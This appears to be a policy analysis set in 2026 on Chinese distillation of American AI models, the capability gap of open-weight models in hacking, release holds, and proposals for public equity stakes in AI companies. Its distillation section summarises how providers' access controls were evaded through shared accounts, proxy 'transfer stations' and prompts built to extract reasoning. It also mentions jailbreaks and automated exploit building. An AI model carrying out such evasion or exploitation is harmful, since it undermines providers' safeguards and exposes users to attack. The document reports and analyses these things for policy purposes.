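American officials attribute part of China's progress to distillation, or training on another model's answers. Distillation is a common research technique, but American companies' terms forbid competitors from using it on their products without permission. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI have reported such copying, according to the America First Policy Institute's *China’s Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI*.

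In a memorandum of 23 April, the White House argued that copies of American models do not match the originals but "appear to perform comparably on select benchmarks". In *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, Lebovic (2026) replied that the copies are no longer always inferior, citing the hacking skills of GLM-5.1, an earlier Z.ai model. According to the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), the White House science director said in July that Moonshot may have run a covert platform for copying American models on a large scale.

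The fullest official account came on 8 September in a joint advisory, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies wrote that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had extracted billions of tokens (the fragments of text that models process) from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since late 2024, and judged that the Chinese government probably knew. Teams of developers shared premium subscriptions and hid the origin of their requests by sending them through resellers and proxies known as "transfer stations". Some requests were designed to draw out a model's step-by-step reasoning.

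The agencies called distillation the "core" of the companies' strategy, which is harder to establish than the copying itself. Developers train large models on trillions of tokens, so billions of copied tokens would be a small share, although worked reasoning from a better model is far more useful than ordinary text. A commission that advises Congress on China offered another explanation for the Chinese models' performance. It credited the country's open ecosystem with letting developers "innovate close to the frontier despite significant compute constraints", as quoted by The News. Both explanations are probably partly right, and the public evidence does not show how good the models would be without copying.

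The advisory recommended defences to American companies but imposed no penalties. Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced a House bill that would punish foreign companies that copy American models this way, according to PixelMind AI's *Congress Pushes to Sanction Chinese Firms Stealing American AI Models*. The Commerce Department had already put Z.ai on a list that restricts American exports to it. Moonshot still published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November.

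Preventing copying is the best reason to control foreigners' access to closed models, but a nationality rule like the one Commerce imposed in June is a poor way to do that. A hospital in Canada would obey the rule, while a company that already uses false accounts and proxies would try to get around it. Detecting those accounts therefore matters more than restricting users by nationality.

### How far behind the open models are

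Researchers measure how far an open-weight model lags behind closed ones by finding when a closed model first performed as well. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) used an index of general ability and counted only publicly available closed models. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337 on the index, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days before Moonshot released Kimi's weights. By 3 December, with no better open model available, the gap had grown to 93 days.

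The research group Epoch AI also measures general ability, but averages the gap over the year. For hacking, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, also from Epoch, compared models on a separate index in October. Britain's AISI and the Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, ran their own tests in the summer. CAISI's results are in its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026).

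| Measured by | Ability | Open-weight model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro (Chinese) | 93 days |
| Raschka, December | General | Amazon Ergo (American) | 177 days |
| Epoch AI, average since January | General | Best available at the time | 4 months |
| Barry, October | Hacking | GLM-5.3 (Chinese) | 6–7 months |
| CAISI, July | General | GLM-5.2 (Chinese) | About 6 months |
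| CAISI, July | Hacking | GLM-5.2 (Chinese) | About 4 months |
| AISI, July | Hacking | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro (Chinese) | 4–7 months |

The Epoch figures suggest that open models are further behind in hacking than in general ability, but CAISI found the opposite for GLM-5.2, so the difference may come from the choice of tests. These gaps are all measured from a closed model's release. American companies have usually had their models for some time before release, so their real lead is longer.

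AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. Its July tests could not show whether open models would match Mythos Preview's sudden advance that spring, but by the autumn the models were doing so. Fasano and colleagues found that GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits on its own, as Mythos Preview could. David Sacks had been roughly correct when he predicted in May that Chinese models would have advanced hacking abilities within six months.

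### How much time a delay buys

Suppose an American company finishes a model that is unusually good at hacking, and a Chinese company publishes the weights of an equally capable one three months later. Under the June order, the government can have the American model for up to 30 days before trusted partners get it. The government's own defenders can use it during that time, but a bank or a browser maker benefits only if officials pass on the flaws they find.

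The effect of the hold depends on whether the Chinese company needs to copy the American model. If it works independently, its model comes out on the same day as it would have without the hold, so the hold shortens the defenders' head start. If it has to train on the American model's answers, the hold delays its model too. The table shows how long defenders outside government would have the American model before anyone could download an equivalent.

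| Gap | No hold | 30-day hold, no copying | 30-day hold, copying essential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three months | 90 days | 60 days | 90 days |
| Seven months | 210 days | 180 days | 210 days |

A 30-day hold could therefore use up a third of these defenders' head start if it lasts three months, or a seventh if it lasts seven. The hold also keeps the closed model away from people who might jailbreak it, but that benefit shrinks once an open model with removable safeguards is available.

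The 18-day shutdown in June was worse for defenders because they lost access as well. Approved organisations got Mythos 5 back after two weeks. Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out 148 days after Anthropic released Mythos 5, and AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found the two models about equal on three simulated networks. The two weeks were therefore nearly a tenth of the defenders' head start. In return, the public got a version of Fable 5 with a stronger safeguard, which justified the lost time only if the jailbreak was as serious as officials claimed.

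Anthropic's restriction of Mythos Preview in April helped defenders because they could use the model while the public could not. Project Glasswing's partners found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities before GLM-5.3 appeared in August. Officials who want more time to prepare should therefore get a model to defenders early and keep any period of exclusive government access short.

Finding flaws protects users only if they receive the repairs. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) used GLM-5.3 to study repairs that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to Firefox users. With about $1,000 of computing, the model identified the flaws and built an attack that could read files on a victim's computer as soon as the victim opened a web page. The attack worked against six recent versions of the browser. Mozilla could close the gap between publishing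 and delivery by delivering its repairs sooner, whatever Washington decides about the next American model.

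## Who should share in the profits of AI companies

In June 2026, while officials were deciding who could use the newest models, Trump and Senator Bernie Sanders both suggested that Americans should own part of the AI companies. Sanders wanted the public to hold half of every large one. Sam Altman reportedly offered the government 5 per cent of OpenAI, while Anthropic discussed taxes that could pay for a dividend. These ideas complicated the government's reviews of new models, because a government that owns shares in a company profits when the company's products sell.

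### Public distrust and fear for jobs

Voters were worried about AI's effect on jobs well before Trump raised the idea. In an April Fox News poll, 56 per cent said AI hurt job creation in the United States, and 21 per cent said it helped. Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026), a poll of 1,690 adults, found that 72 per cent expected AI to lead to fewer job opportunities.

Most of this was fear about the future. In the same Verasight poll, 63 per cent said AI companies had made no difference to their own finances, 25 per cent said the companies had made their finances worse, and 12 per cent said better. The evidence on jobs was also limited. Anthropic (2026) wrote in its economic policy framework that employment growth had been weaker for entry-level workers in the most exposed occupations. It noted that economists' forecasts ranged from modest productivity gains to an economy that doubles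 its output while wages collapse.

People did not think the government was handling AI well. In July 30 per cent of respondents approved of Trump's handling of it and 47 per cent disapproved, according to Puck's *July 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026). The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 65 per cent of Americans, including 53 per cent of Republicans, thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. But distrust of big technology companies had grown too, with 52 per cent calling them a greater threat to the country's future than big government, up from 35 per cent in 2019, according to Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat*.

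Trump heard similar complaints from supporters. Steve Bannon's programme *War Room* repeatedly attacked AI companies over copyright, jobs and the power of a few technologists (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). The White House had rejected Republican lawmakers' attempts to regulate the industry on jobs and child safety. A public stake in AI companies would let Trump offer voters something without adding rules for the industry.

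Investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion in March. In California, unions said they had gathered more than 1.5 million signatures for a one-time 5 per cent tax on billionaires. Governor Gavin Newsom opposed the tax but warned that resentment of billionaires and automation would dominate the next two national elections, according to Axios' *AI billionaires brace for pitchforks* (2026).

### How the idea reached the White House

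OpenAI published a 13-page policy paper on 6 April that proposed payments to citizens from AI-driven growth, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI calls for robot taxes, a public wealth fund* (2026). One idea was a public wealth fund that would include citizens with no investments of their own. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) called the proposals "intentionally early and exploratory".

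Altman had already been privately promoting the idea to administration officials. In the first week of June he took it to Congress, where he met leaders of both parties and Sanders. Cappelletti and Kim (2026) reported that he met Sanders just after the senator announced his plan for the public to own half of companies such as OpenAI.

On 5 June Trump told reporters aboard Air Force One that a stake "almost becomes a partnership with the American public". He said officials were discussing the idea and that people would like AI better if they benefited from its success. When a reporter pointed out that Sanders, a democratic socialist, had proposed something similar, Trump replied that they were not far apart on some economic matters. Supporters in the industry had much smaller stakes in mind, between 1 and 5 per cent, according to Axios' *Trump* (2026).

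Trump planned to meet the companies the following week, but Stan (2026), in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%*, found no clear legal mechanism for either Trump's plan or Sanders's. Ma (2026), in *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*, reported that Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks called Sanders's plan a "stupidity tax" and warned against nationalisation.

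The *Financial Times* reported on 2 July that OpenAI had discussed giving the government 5 per cent of its shares. A person familiar with the matter told Axios that the conversations were "very preliminary".

### Donated shares

Under Altman's plan, OpenAI would give shares to the fund without payment. Altman wanted every leading American developer to contribute the same percentage, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company*. The model was the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests the state's oil wealth and pays residents a yearly dividend. Anthropic, Google and Meta were named as possible participants, but none had commented publicly when The Next Web's *OpenAI has reportedly offered Washington a 5% stake worth $42.6bn* (2026) appeared.

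A company can make such a gift by issuing new shares. If it has 95 shares and issues five more to the fund, the fund owns 5 per cent and each existing owner's stake shrinks by a twentieth. The company spends no cash, so its existing owners bear the cost.

OpenAI's structure makes this harder. A non-profit foundation owns 26 per cent of the business and legally controls it. OpenAI and the government would have to agree whether the fund's shares would carry voting rights and whether the foundation's powers had to change.

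A company may be able to give shares away without a new law, but Congress would have to authorise paying the proceeds to citizens, because the Constitution requires its approval for spending from the Treasury. In February 2025 Trump ordered officials to plan a national wealth fund, but Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute said that "no formal fund exists, and one cannot be created by executive order" (quoted in Leddy, *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*). One suggestion was to put the shares in "Trump accounts", the investment accounts that the government opens for children. This would use an existing programme, but it would leave out most adults unless Congress extended it.

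### Grants for equity

The Trump administration had used a different method with the chipmaker Intel. In August 2025 it took 9.9 per cent of the company in return for federal grants that Intel was due to receive, mainly under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that subsidises chip factories. Intel's shares had risen by nearly 400 per cent by July 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026). The rise made the deal look clever, although chip stocks in general had also risen strongly.

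The government got its Intel shares in exchange for grants that Congress had already approved. OpenAI and Anthropic have no such grants, so Axios expected a deal with them to require an act of Congress. Congress could create a new subsidy for AI companies and ask for equity in return, but taxpayers would then be paying for their stake. That may be reasonable for a factory that the country needs and nobody else will finance, but it is harder to justify for companies that can raise tens of billions of dollars from private investors.

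### Half the shares, paid as a tax

Sanders released the text of the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act on 18 June. The bill would impose a one-time tax, payable in stock, on companies with more than $200 million in annual AI sales, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). Companies that reached the threshold later would owe the tax then. Because the tax would be compulsory, only Congress could enact it.

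The American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank that opposes the bill, points out that companies could not pay the tax with existing shares and would have to issue new ones. A company with 100 shares would have to create another 100 to give the public half, reducing an investor's 10 per cent stake to 5 per cent.

Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026) reported that the fund would also receive half of any shares issued later, including those for employees. A company that wanted to give an engineer 100 shares would have to issue 200. This would stop companies from diluting the public's stake, but AI companies often pay staff in shares or sell shares to raise money, and both would become much more expensive.

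The bill covers data centres, computing infrastructure and advanced robotics as well as companies that sell models. A company with other businesses would have 90 days to separate them from its AI business. This would be extremely hard for Google or Microsoft, which use the same data centres and staff for AI and older products.

*The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, proposed giving the government control as well as money. The government would have voting shares and equal representation on each company's board, so that it could block harmful decisions. An independent commission of seven members would manage the fund. The president would nominate them from a list provided by Congress, subject to Senate confirmation, and no more than four could come from one party. One seat would go to an expert on AI safety and another to a representative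 of labour, according to the senator's summary of the bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*.

The main argument for taking shares without payment is that the companies built their models from other people's work. The LPE Project, a left-leaning group that studies law and political economy, describes the tax as partial compensation for the data companies trained their models on, often without consent. DeHaven replies that Alaska and Norway built their funds from natural resources that their governments already owned or controlled.

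The training data gives the public a moral claim to some of the profits, but it is not a reason to set the share at half. An equal payment to everyone also would not compensate the writers, artists and programmers whose work contributed most. The case for public ownership is stronger if AI moves a large part of national income from wages to profits, because shares would then give people an income that did not depend on having a job.

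### A dividend paid from taxes

A government can also share in AI companies' profits without owning a stake in them. On 10 June Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay suggesting that governments might need to fund a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, if AI permanently reduced the demand for workers. A tax on "relevant companies" or a higher capital gains tax could pay for it, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic CEO Floats Tax on AI Firms to Fund Universal Income* (2026). Newsday reported that Anthropic was also committing $200 million to support research on such policies.

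Anthropic's framework, also published in June, is more cautious than this suggests. It ties each response to the unemployment rate:

- At about 5 per cent unemployment, the government would expand investment accounts for citizens, which could include equity in AI companies.
- At about 10 per cent, it would lengthen unemployment benefits and pay for retraining.
- Above historical peaks, it might need new taxes, such as levies on AI use, and new ways to distribute the money, including a basic income or an AI wealth fund.

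Anthropic called the last group "candidate mechanisms" and wrote that it was not yet ready to advocate specific ones. Sanders's summary lists Anthropic as having proposed a national fund with stakes in AI, which overstates the company's support.

Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who was running for Congress, had put forward a more specific plan in April. His "AI dividend" would begin only if AI displaced a meaningful number of workers. The money would come from a tax on AI use, shares in the leading companies and changes to the tax code, according to Axios' *Alex Bores rolls out "AI dividend" plan to share AI wealth* (2026).

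Congress would have to pass any of these taxes. They have an advantage over shares because the government knows how to collect taxes and could start with a low rate. A levy on tokens, the units AI companies bill customers for, would raise money even from a company with no profits. But companies would probably pass some of the levy on to customers, so a hospital or small business using AI would help pay for the dividend.

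### How voters see public ownership

Support for Sanders's idea was surprisingly high in the Verasight poll. Half the respondents read that "a Senator" had proposed making AI companies transfer 50 per cent of their stock to a fund owned by the American public, and 69 per cent of that group supported the proposal. The other half read the same question with Sanders's name in it, and 64 per cent supported it. The gap is small enough that it could be due to chance, so naming Sanders may have made little difference.

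The question described a benefit but no costs, and respondents could only support or oppose the plan, strongly or somewhat. The Next Web's *Most Americans now say the public should own half* gave the wording as one reason for caution, along with objections about property rights and investment. A CNBC poll in July found voters "wary of government ownership in companies", according to the headline listed by Opinion Today (2026). In the *July Harvard Caps / Harris Poll*, 78 per cent of voters said they preferred free enterprise to socialism.

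People may well like a fund "owned by the American public" and dislike "government ownership", even though a federal fund would fit both descriptions. Verasight's *Americans want policymakers to focus on AI* (2026) reports another poll, in which people chose from seven AI policies. The most popular, chosen by 39.9 per cent, was taxing AI companies and data centres to pay everyone a dividend. Only 8.7 per cent wanted policymakers to do nothing. The polls show much clearer support for sharing the money than for any particular way of doing it.

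### How much each person would get

A 5 per cent stake in a company worth $850 billion, close to OpenAI's valuation in March, is worth $42.5 billion, or $125 each if divided among 340 million people. A 50 per cent stake is worth $425 billion, or $1,250 each.

These sums are the value of the shares, which a fund would normally keep. If it paid out 4 per cent of its value a year, the smaller stake would provide $1.7 billion, or $5 per person, and the larger one $17 billion, or $50 per person. The payments rise and fall in proportion to the valuation:

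| Value of the companies | Shares per person, 5% stake | Yearly payment, 5% stake | Shares per person, 50% stake | Yearly payment, 50% stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $425 billion | $62.50 | $2.50 | $625 | $25 |
| $850 billion | $125 | $5 | $1,250 | $50 |
| $1.75 trillion | $257 | $10 | $2,574 | $103 |
| $14 trillion | $2,059 | $82 | $20,588 | $824 |

The last row shows why Sanders could promise so much more than Altman. Sen. Bernie Sanders's office estimates in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that the fund would be worth $7 trillion, which implies that the companies it covers are worth $14 trillion in total. A 5 per cent annual payout would come to $350 billion, or just over $1,000 per person. But Sanders also wanted the payout to help fund health care, education and housing, which would leave less for cheques.

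A fund needs cash to make payments, and many of the most valuable AI companies were not making a profit in June. When reporters asked Sanders about this, he said, "We will see what happens," according to Fortune (2026). If the companies paid no dividends, the fund would have to sell shares. Selling 5 per cent of its holding each year would reduce a 50 per cent stake to about 30 per cent in ten years, and the public would lose its equal vote after the first sale. Sanders's plan to control the companies therefore works only if they become profitable enough to pay large dividends.

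Payments could also vary a lot. Alaska paid each resident $3,284 in 2022 and $1,000 in 2025, according to the bill text published by Sen. Bernie Sanders's office. Sanders argues in his summary that if AI companies lost value, the companies would bear the losses, not the government. The government would not have paid for the shares, but the fund would still shrink, and people who relied on the payments would get less.

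The payment from 5 per cent of one company is too small to make up for a lost job or even to cover a month's subscription to most AI products. Altman's plan would become significant only if many companies joined and their value rose enormously. Its supporters can reply that this is exactly when people would need it. Anthropic similarly argues for starting investment accounts early, since they need time to grow.

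### Anthropic's stock listing

Anthropic went public on 19 November, selling 980 million shares at $83 each and raising about $81 billion in what the Associated Press called the biggest initial public offering ever (*Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, 2026). The share price rose 17 per cent on the first day, which valued the company at roughly $1.75 trillion, about twice OpenAI's March valuation.

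At that price, a gift of 5 per cent of Anthropic would be worth $87.5 billion, more than the whole offering raised. It would come at the expense of a much larger group of owners, including ordinary investors who had just bought shares. But a listed company has a public share price, so the government and the company would no longer have to argue about the stake's value.

The price fell below $83 within a week, Terrats reported in *Is Anthropic's IPO a boom or a bust?* (2026), but by 4 December it was about 45 per cent above that level, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026). The value of a fund that held only AI shares would change as quickly, which is a good reason to base payments on an average over several years.

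The listing also let Americans with savings share in Anthropic's profits without any government programme, but it did nothing for those with no money to invest, the people OpenAI had in mind in its April paper.

Sanders's bill has not become law and will expire with the current Congress. CPA Practice Advisor's *Sovereign Wealth Fund Tax on AI Companies Unveiled by Sanders* described it as unlikely to pass while Republicans controlled Congress. Even if the next Senate passed a new version, Trump could veto it. He has shown interest in public stakes, but never in taking half of a company by force.

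### The government as owner and regulator

The strongest objection to public ownership is that it gives the government a reason to favour the companies it regulates. The security expert Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders, his co-author on a book about AI and democracy, make this argument in their *Guardian* essay, *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (Sanders and Schneier, 2026). They share the senator's goals but think there are better ways to achieve them. They expect a government with shares to remove rules, suppress competition and encourage the use of AI where it does not belong. *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan*, the version published on Schneier on Security, gives the example of Nvidia. The fund's managers would promote the company's chip sales at home and abroad as eagerly as any private investor.

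In 2026 the conflict would have been immediate. Suppose a month's delay to a new model cut the value of an $850 billion company by 2 per cent, or $17 billion. A government with 5 per cent of the shares would lose $850 million, and one with half would lose $8.5 billion. The smaller loss is tiny compared with the federal budget, but it might matter to officials who had promised voters a yearly payment. The larger loss would put serious pressure on anyone who wanted to keep testing the model.

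The American Action Forum fears the opposite, that government officials on company boards would slow innovation and deprive customers of new products. Senator Sanders would agree with part of this, since he wants the public to be able to slow AI down. Both fears could prove right, because a government with votes and shares could delay a product for political reasons one year and protect the company from regulation the next to raise its dividend.

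Non-voting shares would keep officials out of the boardroom. The Intel deal came close to this, because the government took no board seat and agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters. But with non-voting shares, the government would still have a financial interest in the companies, and it would lack the public control that Senator Sanders considers essential. Such shares address the American Action Forum's objections better than Schneier's.

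An independent fund would further separate the people who own the shares from those who test the models. Senator Sanders's bill would require the commissioners to promote public safety and fair competition as well as the fund's finances, and to follow conflict-of-interest rules. These are real safeguards, but the president would still choose the commissioners from Congress's list, and the Treasury would receive the dividend. A White House that wanted a larger payment before an election could still press Commerce to finish a review without going through the fund.

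Altman's plan to collect the same percentage from every leading developer would reduce favouritism between companies. If the government owned 5 per cent of OpenAI and none of Anthropic, it would gain from restricting Anthropic's models. David Sherman of io.net, a cloud computing network, told Axios that a stake would give one company a "government stamp of approval" while others struggled to afford computing power. Equal stakes would remove much of the incentive to favour one large company over another, but the fund would still benefit if officials hindered start-ups and open-weight developers outside it.

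Defenders of public stakes can also point out that the government already profits from successful companies through taxes. The corporate tax takes 21 per cent of a company's taxable profits, a larger claim than a 5 per cent stake would give, and the government still regulates banks and drug companies. However, the tax applies to every profitable company, so officials gain little by helping one at the expense of another. A general tax is therefore the safest way to share AI profits without giving the government a stake in particular companies.

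### Whether profit sharing affected any release

No public evidence shows that the government approved, delayed or restricted a model because of an offer of shares. The suspicion that it did comes mainly from timing. The 5 per cent offer became public while OpenAI was limiting GPT-5.6 to approved customers at the government's request, and the general release followed a week later. An investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that the proposal looked like a "political move" to win the administration's favour.

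The administration had also traded regulatory approval for ownership rights before. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), U.S. Steel won approval for its merger with Nippon Steel by giving the White House a "golden share", which lets the government veto plant closures and some other decisions. This precedent makes it reasonable to ask whether officials wanted something similar from AI companies, but it is not evidence that they did.

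The history of the offer suggests that it was not a simple exchange of shares for the release of GPT-5.6. Altman had been discussing a public stake with officials for about a year, starting long before anyone asked OpenAI to delay the model. The general release came a week before the offer became public, at about the time he had told staff to expect it. But officials knew about the idea throughout the review, so the timing does not rule out that it improved OpenAI's standing with them. Nothing published links the unspecified changes OpenAI made during the review to shares.

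None of the commitments Anthropic published when Commerce let Fable 5 return involved equity or payments. In June, the company had supported putting AI shares in citizens' accounts, but as a general policy for Congress to consider. It had not publicly offered the government any of its own shares.

The same officials could easily end up negotiating stakes in AI companies and overseeing their model releases. Commerce runs the CHIPS programme that produced the Intel stake, and also ordered Anthropic to restrict its models. Bessent took part in the talks over GPT-5.6, and the Treasury would hold the shares under Sanders's bill. If the government negotiates a stake in an AI company, it could at least assign the negotiations to people with no say over releases and publish the dates and terms of any offer.
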